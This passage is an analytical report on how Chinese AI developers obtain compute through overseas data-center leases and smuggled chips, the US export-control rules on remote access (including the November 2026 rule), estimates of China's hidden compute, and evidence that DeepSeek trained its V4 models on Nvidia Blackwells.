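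The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured access to about 15,000 B200s through a $1.2 billion deal with Datasection, a Japanese provider with a data center in Osaka. That is $80,000 a chip, or about $3 an hour for each chip if the contract runs for three years. This is close to an ordinary market price, which makes the reported figures more believable. Datasection is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange and has to disclose large contracts, but Tencent's identity as the customer came from the newspaper's sources.

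The chain of companies is clearest in the case of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI for finance and drug research. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million. INF Tech was to use them in Jakarta. The seller was Aivres, the server company that also supplied Megaspeed. The cluster's 5,800 H100e could complete the example run in a month, which is plenty for a start-up with specialized models.

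In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that the practice had grown since Washington restricted the H20 that April. This is unusually direct evidence of training, though it comes from unnamed people and doesn't show how much capacity Alibaba uses. Apex's reported prepayment of $4.2 billion suggests the possible scale. At Tencent's price per chip, it would rent about 52,000 B200s for the same term, or about 130,000 H100e. This conversion is only a rough guide, because Alibaba may have bought a different term, other chips, or capacity that its providers had not yet built.

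| Customer | Provider and place | Source and date of report | Chips | H100e | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | 36,000 B200s, planned | 90,000 | About $2.5 billion, hardware |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | Financial Times, December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | $1.2 billion, contract |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | About $100 million, hardware |
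| Unnamed company | Data center in Malaysia | The Wall Street Journal, June 2025 | About 300 servers | 2,400 if H100s | Unknown |

The values measure different things. Tencent's $1.2 billion is what the customer pays over the life of the contract, so it includes electricity, staff and the provider's profit. The other two are what the provider pays for equipment. Even those are hard to compare. Aolani's hardware comes to about $69,000 a chip and Indosat's to about $43,000, and the larger figure probably includes networking and storage that the smaller one leaves out.

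These leases are larger than the documented smuggling. The deliveries that prosecutors specified in the four American cases compared earlier total perhaps 20,000 H100e. Tencent's contract is for nearly twice that amount, and ByteDance's plan with Aolani is for more than four times that amount.

### From a signed contract to a trained model

A contract can precede a working cluster by a year or more because the provider has to obtain the chips, connect the racks and secure enough electricity. At about 1.8 kilowatts a chip, Aolani's 36,000 B200s would need some 65 megawatts before cooling. The Wall Street Journal described the cluster as a plan in March 2026, so it can't have contributed to a model that ByteDance released in 2025. It is unclear how much of the cluster was running when the law changed that November.

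Customs records for the delivery, the site's electricity use, or a listed provider's revenue from the contract would be better evidence that the capacity is running. Revenue is especially useful because customers usually start paying the full rate when the provider hands over working machines, although an advance payment shows only that the customer expects to receive them.

A running cluster may also be used for something other than training. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of TikTok users outside China, and Alibaba sells cloud services across Southeast Asia. Both have good reason to keep chips near those customers, since distance slows responses. Some of the rented capacity would therefore exist even if the United States had never restricted chip exports to China.

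The layout of a cluster is a clue to whether a customer is using it for training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place with fast connections, while a customer who only answers users' questions can spread smaller groups of chips over many sites. The Aolani and Datasection arrangements look suitable for training by this test, but the same racks also serve large models very efficiently, and a company can train on them for three months and then switch them to serving customers.

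The Financial Times report on Alibaba and ByteDance and the account of the engineers who flew to Malaysia are valuable despite lacking chip counts, because they describe actual training. The larger figures describe capacity that the customer could have used for training.

### The diffusion rule and the gap it left

The Biden administration tried to limit where chips could accumulate through its diffusion rule, published on January 15, 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule placed every country in one of three tiers. China and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the third. Malaysia and Indonesia were in the second, where each country would have a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts that at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government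 could double its country's quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

The quota would have affected Chinese tenants indirectly. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani totals 90,000 H100e, nearly twice Malaysia's basic allowance for all its data centers. Unless the provider had a separate authorization, the U.S. government would have had to approve most of the chips. The rule also required some buyers to give certifications, which covered access sold as a cloud service, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

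It also created a control on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Without such a control, a developer can lawfully train a model abroad and bring its weights home.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into a different part of the regulations. After the announcement, exporters could not tell whether that requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule.

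The uncertainty lasted a year, until BIS published guidance on May 31, 2026, that the requirement had applied throughout. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was only clarifying rules in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* was more critical, saying the administration had "left the door open" during that year and noting that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in that time. Data centers did not have to switch off or stop servicing the chips they already had.

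Some Chinese companies may therefore own chips in Malaysia that their subsidiaries bought that year. These chips would not appear in China's customs data or in any rental contract, yet a parent company could train models on them from Beijing.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, in line with an executive order.

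Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule applies according to where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider licence applications case by case.

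BIS regulates remote use indirectly, by controlling the movement of the chip and considering who will use it afterwards. It still does not treat a remote login as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

A provider can also come to need a licence years after delivery. If it imported chips in 2025 for a Korean customer and rented them to Tencent in 2027, it would need a licence for that change of use, even though the chips never left the building. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this holds whether or not the chips' current holder took part in the original sale. Building an American chip into a foreign server does not avoid the control either, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

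Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues supplying them without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is powerful for a cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for a company that exists to serve a single Chinese tenant with the chips it already has.

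A second rule now requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS considers these countries to have an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Oracle could therefore keep importing chips into Johor without this licence, but it would still need one to supply ByteDance above the threshold. Japan is not on the list, so whether Datasection needs a licence depends only on its tenant.

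BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user, from the data-center licence. It does not regard them as the same threat to national security. ByteDance benefits most obviously, because TikTok depends on such a system. But the chips that rank videos can usually also train language models. An operator that rents out whole servers may see only how much power and bandwidth the tenant uses, so it will have to trust the tenant's description of the work or find a way to check it.

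The rule does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. It requires a licence when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers. A company renting chips in Texas, for example, would be using hardware that had never left the United States.

BIS also used the rule to formally repeal most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. If a Chinese company trains a model abroad under a licence, or below the threshold, that control will not stop it from taking the weights home.

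### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 of either chip. A B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 B200s. B200s in 72-chip racks run a little faster, so four of those racks fall just below the threshold and five exceed it.

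The threshold is very small compared with the leases above. ByteDance's plan with Aolani is about 120 times the threshold, Tencent's contract about 50 times and INF Tech's cluster nearly eight times. The engineers with the hard drives would have used about three times the threshold if their servers held H100s. The example training run would take about 230 days on 760 H100s.

A company below the threshold could still test ideas on small models, generate training data or serve a modest number of customers. A developer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. BIS partly anticipated this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Training one model on all ten sites would require such links, but running ten separate experiments would not. The rule therefore restricts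 large training runs more tightly than research.

The counting method will matter to providers as much as the number. Morrison Foerster identifies both as key issues for public comments and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

### The argument over past leases

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If some of the earlier deployments needed licences, providers could face penalties for contracts they believed were lawful.

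Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese parent, but the meaning of "destined for" is open to dispute. When Aolani buys chips to fill a contract with ByteDance, Aolani owns them and takes delivery. But a prosecutor could argue that a cluster built for one tenant was destined for that tenant from the beginning. The argument would be much weaker for a large cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

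The narrower reading has more support. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules, and Wiley states that US controls did not bar data centers from offering such access before the new rule. The 90-day term also supports this reading, because it would be odd to let operators continue doing something that was already illegal. Rental was therefore mostly lawful, with some doubt about clusters that providers bought expressly for a Chinese tenant.

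### The case for the rule and the objections to it

Supporters note that a model trained in Johor has the same abilities as one trained in Shenzhen. If the controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train, they argue, it makes little sense to keep the chips out of China but let those developers use them abroad. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, called cloud access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to close gaps that China had exploited for years.

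BIS emphasizes military risk, arguing that large amounts of rented compute could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The reported leases give little direct support for that concern, since the customers are consumer internet companies and a start-up in finance and drug research. They give much stronger support for the argument that leasing circumvents export controls, because Chinese companies did turn to overseas chips when they lost access to the H20.

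The rule may also let officials, if not the public, learn how much capacity Chinese developers rent, which nobody knows at present. It requires providers to investigate their customers' ownership, and it requires data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

One objection to ending these leases is that it could increase smuggling and reduce American leverage. Rented chips stay in a country where the provider can cut off the tenant and American officials may be able to inspect the hardware, while smuggled chips are beyond their reach. If Chinese companies lose their leases, some will turn to Huawei, but others may pay more for smuggled Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips are already affordable compared with renting. The Financial Times found B200s selling in China for about $61,000 each in racks of eight, while Tencent is apparently paying $80,000 per chip for a rental that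 includes power and maintenance.

Leases are also difficult to police. A front company that buys servers must at least show inspectors a warehouse, but one that rents compute needs only a contract, a bank account and a plausible business. The hardware will be exactly where the provider says it is, so instead of counting machines, inspectors would have to find out who is logging in and who is paying. This is possible, since payments exposed ALX Solutions.

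Some critics have questioned how the government wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This criticism raises the question of whether the officials who must process the licences had enough say in how the system would work, though it does not show that the threshold is wrong.

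American policy is also inconsistent about location. The H200 rule of January 2026 treats a chip that a Chinese company owns in Johor more strictly than one it owns in Shenzhen, even though the chip in Johor is easier to inspect.

### The position in early December 2026

The rule has had little time to affect anyone's compute. Existing services can continue without a licence until mid-February 2027, so companies with running clusters have a strong incentive to finish training runs before then. Some shipments already in transit had a 30-day exemption, and the comment period runs until January 19.

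Blacklisting Megaspeed and Apex has probably affected Alibaba more immediately because it restricts deliveries of new hardware, but it does not remove chips already installed.

Congress may go further. Lawler's bill has passed the House, and senators have proposed measures to track chips and to let Congress review licences for sales to China, ABC News reported in November. A statute would be harder to undo than this rule. The diffusion rule lasted four months before a new administration declined to enforce it, and a future Commerce Department could abandon this one in the same way.

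## How much compute China has, and what share is hidden

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, roughly half of it from smuggled and rented chips. The estimate for rented compute, the largest of the four sources, is the least certain.

### Estimates of rented compute

ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Like its smuggling figure, the estimate comes from a simulation, in which Aqib Zakaria gave each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor affects the result most. INF Tech's cluster has a narrow range because reporters learned how many chips it holds. Zakaria added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports,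 then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

The four leases with chip counts in the previous section total about 136,000 H100e, or 13% of ChinaTalk's median, and most of the rest is guesswork.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is how much Chinese companies rent according to press reports and company statements. The upper bound, about 9 million H100e, is all the capacity in the world that they could conceivably rent. To calculate the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run a cloud business left about 16 million, and subtracting the compute that cloud companies set aside for the leading American AI developers left 11 million. Part of that belongs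 to a mixed group of smaller Nvidia customers, and sorting through them brought the total down to about 9 million.

Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if no other cloud customer rented any, so this upper bound rules out very little. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million would be about 11% of the 9 million available to rent, which is believable for a country with several of the world's largest internet companies.

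Even 670,000 isn't a firm minimum, because some of the reported leases may be for clusters that aren't running yet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under five- to seven-year contracts.

Chinese companies have reportedly trained models on rented chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. This objection is weak because during training the chips exchange data mostly with each other, inside one building.

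### Adding up the four sources

The table gives ChinaTalk's figures in thousands of H100e.

| Source | Median | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904 | 560–1,100 | 32% |
| **Visible compute** | **1,364** | | **48%** |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 | 16% |
| Rented chips | 1,026 | 600–1,800 | 36% |
| **Hidden compute** | **1,478** | | **52%** |
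| **Total** | **2,842** | **1,800–4,800** | |

ChinaTalk's total is slightly more than double the visible compute. The low and high ends of the total's interval again match the sums of the components' low and high ends, so the interval is too wide if the errors are independent.

Estimates of China's visible compute are fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, counting only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's figure for the same three makers is 5.8%, but the two estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI.

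Other assumptions about smuggling and rental change the hidden share less than one might expect:

| Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Total, millions of H100e | Hidden share | Total ÷ visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 | ChinaTalk, 1,026,000 | 2.8 | 52% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 | ChinaTalk, 1,026,000 | 3.1 | 55% | 2.2 |
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 | King, 670,000 | 2.5 | 45% | 1.8 |
| ChinaTalk's low end | ChinaTalk's low end | 2.2 | 37% | 1.6 |
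| ChinaTalk's high end | ChinaTalk's high end | 4.5 | 70% | 3.3 |

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100e make up roughly a third of China's total compute, but that total excludes rented chips. Including ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips lowers the smuggled share to 22%. The second row may count some of Megaspeed's chips twice, as both smuggled and rented.

Hidden compute matters more for training than its share of the total suggests. Almost half of the legal imports, measured in H100e, are H20s, which are better at serving users than at training. Without the H20 and its AMD counterpart, legal imports are about 218,000 H100e. Hidden chips, most of them H100s or better, total almost seven times that. The main visible alternative is the 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips, but engineers get less performance from those than their specifications list.

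### Working backwards from use

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. Its analyst Nick Corvino worked out how much computing China's AI services and training runs need, then how many chips the country must own to supply it. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy serving users at an average moment | Sum of estimates for each use | 237,000 |
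| Chips installed for serving | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | About 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% allows for quiet hours and spare capacity. The training figure starts from the one run DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. ChinaTalk raised this by half because it suspects Chinese developers of underreporting. It then estimated how many runs of various sizes 20 organizations do in a year, with allowances for failed experiments, research, and video and driving models. It assumed that training clusters work for four months a year at 80% use, which gives 2,336 hours per chip.

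The last step has the largest effect on the total. It assumes that 20% of chips are in use, and so multiplies the preceding result by five to account for chips that are in transit, in newly built clusters or in reserve. ChinaTalk considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Because this range is so wide, the estimate's match with the supply-side total to within a few percent is mostly luck, and only weakly confirms that total.

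The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips that are working at a given moment, so only the number of working chips should be divided by 20%. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, namely the 45% of serving chips that are waiting for requests and the training chips between runs. Averaged over the year, training keeps only about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the serving chips in use brings the total to 271,000 H100e, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.36 million, almost exactly China's visible stock. On this reading, the demand-side estimate is consistent with China having no hidden compute, though at 10% use it would again fit the larger total.

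An official statistic gives some reason to doubt the 20% figure. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) reports that 71.4% of the racks in China's computing facilities were in use at the end of June 2026. This statistic leaves out chips still in warehouses, and a rack can be in use while its chips do little. Still, it would be odd for most of the country's AI chips to sit idle while over two-thirds of racks across all types of data centers were in use.

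The estimate for serving users is no more certain. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. It allots only 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use 1,000 tokens a day, which implies about 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e. Casual users may get smaller and cheaper models, but that alone probably doesn't explain a sixteenfold difference.

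Official token counts also show how unreliable it is to estimate compute from token use. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, said daily use had reached 100 trillion tokens by the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). At 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, processing 100 trillion a day would take 5.2 million H100e running constantly, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. For 237,000 H100e to handle the same traffic, each would have to process almost 18 million tokens an hour. That may be possible if most of the tokens are input rather than output, since models process input much faster. The conversion from tokens to chips can therefore be off by a factor of 20, which is too imprecise to tell whether China has 1.4 million H100e or 2.8 million.

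### The official capacity figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total for "intelligent computing capacity", measured in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second). The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

Converting this to H100e requires knowing the precision of the operations, which most announcements omit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the chip performs about half as many at 16 bits. The official total is therefore about 800,000 H100e if it counts 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones. A repost of a later announcement, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, gives the precision as 16-bit. The 16-bit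 reading is also more plausible because 800,000 H100e would be far less than the chips China is known to have bought and made.

The official figure of 1.6 million falls between ChinaTalk's visible stock of 1.36 million and the 1.82 million that includes smuggled chips. It would be the best available evidence on smuggling if officials explained what they count. Data centers that report their capacity to a ministry have little reason to leave out smuggled chips, because Chinese law does not forbid owning them. But the total may also include older hardware that ChinaTalk does not count, and it may exclude chips that no one has switched on. It presumably excludes chips rented abroad.

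The growth of the official figure is harder to explain than its level. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, double the figure from six months earlier. At 16-bit precision, the increase is about 810,000 H100e. Sales of the H20 had largely stopped by then, and all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, from several years of production, come to only 904,000. Smuggled chips could account for part of the jump, as could a backlog of H20s coming into service or a change in what officials count. The change in counting is quite likely, given how abrupt the doubling was.

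### China's share of world compute

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers. An older Epoch AI dataset, which covers large clusters rather than sales, put China's share at 15% in May 2025.

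Epoch AI's newest estimate, from customs records, puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The method relies on the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Ten percent of 20 million H100e is 2 million, close to the visible stock plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. The match may not be a coincidence, because customs data can include smuggled servers if the Chinese importer declared them. But the 10% also covers part of 2026 and does not separate lawful chips from smuggled ones.

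何 adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China is thus only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as expected given China's many H20s and Ascends.

World totals also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. China's total should be reduced by a similar proportion, and probably by more for smuggled servers that arrive without the manufacturer's support.

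### Comparison with single American developers

A comparison with individual companies is more useful for judging who can train what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers had for research, training and serving users in December 2025. The ranges for China below run from the sum of ChinaTalk's low estimates to the sum of its high estimates.

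| Who | Millions of H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| All of China, visible | 1.36 | 0.96–1.67 |
| All of China, visible and smuggled | 1.82 | 1.15–3.02 |
| All of China, with rented chips | 2.84 | 1.75–4.82 |

The evidence for OpenAI is much better than the evidence for China. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that to chips using the power needs of Nvidia's servers and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the power-based estimate.

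Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry has inside China, including smuggled chips. If chips rented overseas are included, China has about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI. The Chinese total is spread across more than a dozen competing developers, universities, government bodies and video recommendations, while OpenAI is one company with one main line of models. Epoch AI does not yet publish comparable estimates for Chinese developers.

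The comparison also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's training figure. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, or roughly 870,000 H100e by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate for all training in China is 128,000 H100e, about a seventh of that. The estimate is probably too low, because it scales up from a single efficient run in 2024 and assumes that training clusters spend most of the year on other work.

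### Growth in 2026

China's official AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. At 16-bit precision, that is about 2.6 million H100e inside China, a million more than in December. Few H200s had reached the mainland, so the increase must be mostly Chinese chips, smuggled chips and hardware that companies bought earlier.

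At this pace, official capacity would roughly double over the year. That is close to the slowest of ChinaTalk's three scenarios for 2026, in which demand for serving users doubles and the total reaches about 5 million H100e. The faster scenarios, in which demand grows fivefold and tenfold, require 11 million and 22 million H100e, and the official data show no sign of stocks that large. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026). That would be about 10 million H100e, twice what Google owned at the end of 2025.

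American companies are adding compute faster than Chinese companies. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Google's own chips alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 70% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China could use nine months earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as its spending, the company would end 2026 with over 5 million H100e, about as much as China would have if its total compute, including hidden compute, had doubled.

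No one has published a new count of China's hidden compute for late 2026, but two decisions could change the hidden share quickly. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, and nothing else in ChinaTalk's count changed, the hidden share would fall from 52% to 43%. If the November rule ended all offshore rental, the total would shrink to 1.8 million H100e, and smuggled chips would make up a quarter of it.

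## What is known about individual Chinese developers

National totals don't show which developer trained which model on which chips, but there is some direct evidence about individual companies, mostly DeepSeek. DeepSeek is privately held and does not have to publish accounts, so outsiders rely on its research papers, news reports, a leaked transcript and, since November 2026, an analysis of its models. None of the claims about DeepSeek in the table below comes from a company filing or a named US official.

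| Claim about DeepSeek | Source | Would the chips be hidden compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Its parent had over 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 | Newspaper report | No, the purchases were lawful |
| It trained its V3 model on H800s | Its own technical paper | No |
| It had at least 10,000 H100s in early 2025 | Unnamed industry sources | Yes |
| It used several thousand smuggled Blackwells in 2025 | Six unnamed people | Yes |
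| It trained its next model on Blackwells | One unnamed US official | Yes |
| It started both V4 models on Blackwells | Inference from the published weights | Yes, smuggled or rented |
| It had about 20,000 H100e in May 2026 | Leaked transcript | Possibly some of them |

### DeepSeek's chips up to early 2025

DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, and it was buying AI chips years before it founded DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,200 H100s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms. The purchases were lawful because the export controls did not begin until October 2022.

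In early 2025 SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 10,000 older A100s. The Hopper chips were at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Together, all these chips are equivalent to about 27,700 H100s. Chinese companies could at some point lawfully buy every model except the H100, so even if SemiAnalysis was right, only about 36% of DeepSeek's compute had to be hidden.

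DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS points out that the company would have had good reason to conceal any H100s, because disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is the model's design. Many of its innovations reduce the data that chips have to exchange, and slow data exchange is the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek therefore probably used many H800s, but this does not rule out other chips elsewhere in the company. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on H100s.

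In April 2025, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. Its calculations showed that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but it could not confirm that they had. It described the difficulty of inferring the hardware used from a finished model as a gap in American capability.

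### Blackwells and DeepSeek V4

In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Six people with knowledge of the matter said that the chips first went to data centers in countries that could lawfully buy them, and that smugglers then dismantled the servers and brought them into China in pieces.

Having six sources makes the smuggling claim more credible than having one would, but readers can't tell whether each source had first-hand knowledge. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. That objection is weaker now that American prosecutors have alleged a scheme involving thousands of replica servers.

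In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). US officials also thought DeepSeek might try to erase the evidence, according to gentic.news' *DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit*. The official who spoke to Reuters may have seen intelligence that journalists can't get, but was unnamed and published no evidence, so the claim has to be taken on trust.

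Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided the first public technical evidence in November 2026. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and how a chip lays them out depends partly on its number of processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs recovered those traces from published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for one that would reproduce the traces.

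In a search that large, the best match produced by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the average, but the best match for each of the six models linked to Blackwells was at least 49 standard deviations above it. The method's results also matched the developer's own account for all 24 models whose hardware was public. The estimates below assume that developers used the same kind of chip throughout each model's training, usually for two to three months.

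| Model | Released | Matching chips | Estimated number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 2,500–3,750 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 5,000–6,250 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 5,000–7,500 |

The H100e column counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. The estimates are rough, and the full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

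DeepSeek's use of Blackwells is now well supported, since the weights provide evidence independent of the unnamed sources and the estimated cluster sizes are consistent with "several thousand" chips. The evidence that smugglers supplied the chips is much weaker. The weights can't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have left the same traces by renting a cluster in Malaysia. A developer could also start a model on one machine and train it on another, though it would have little reason to.

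### Liang's 20,000 chips and the move to Huawei

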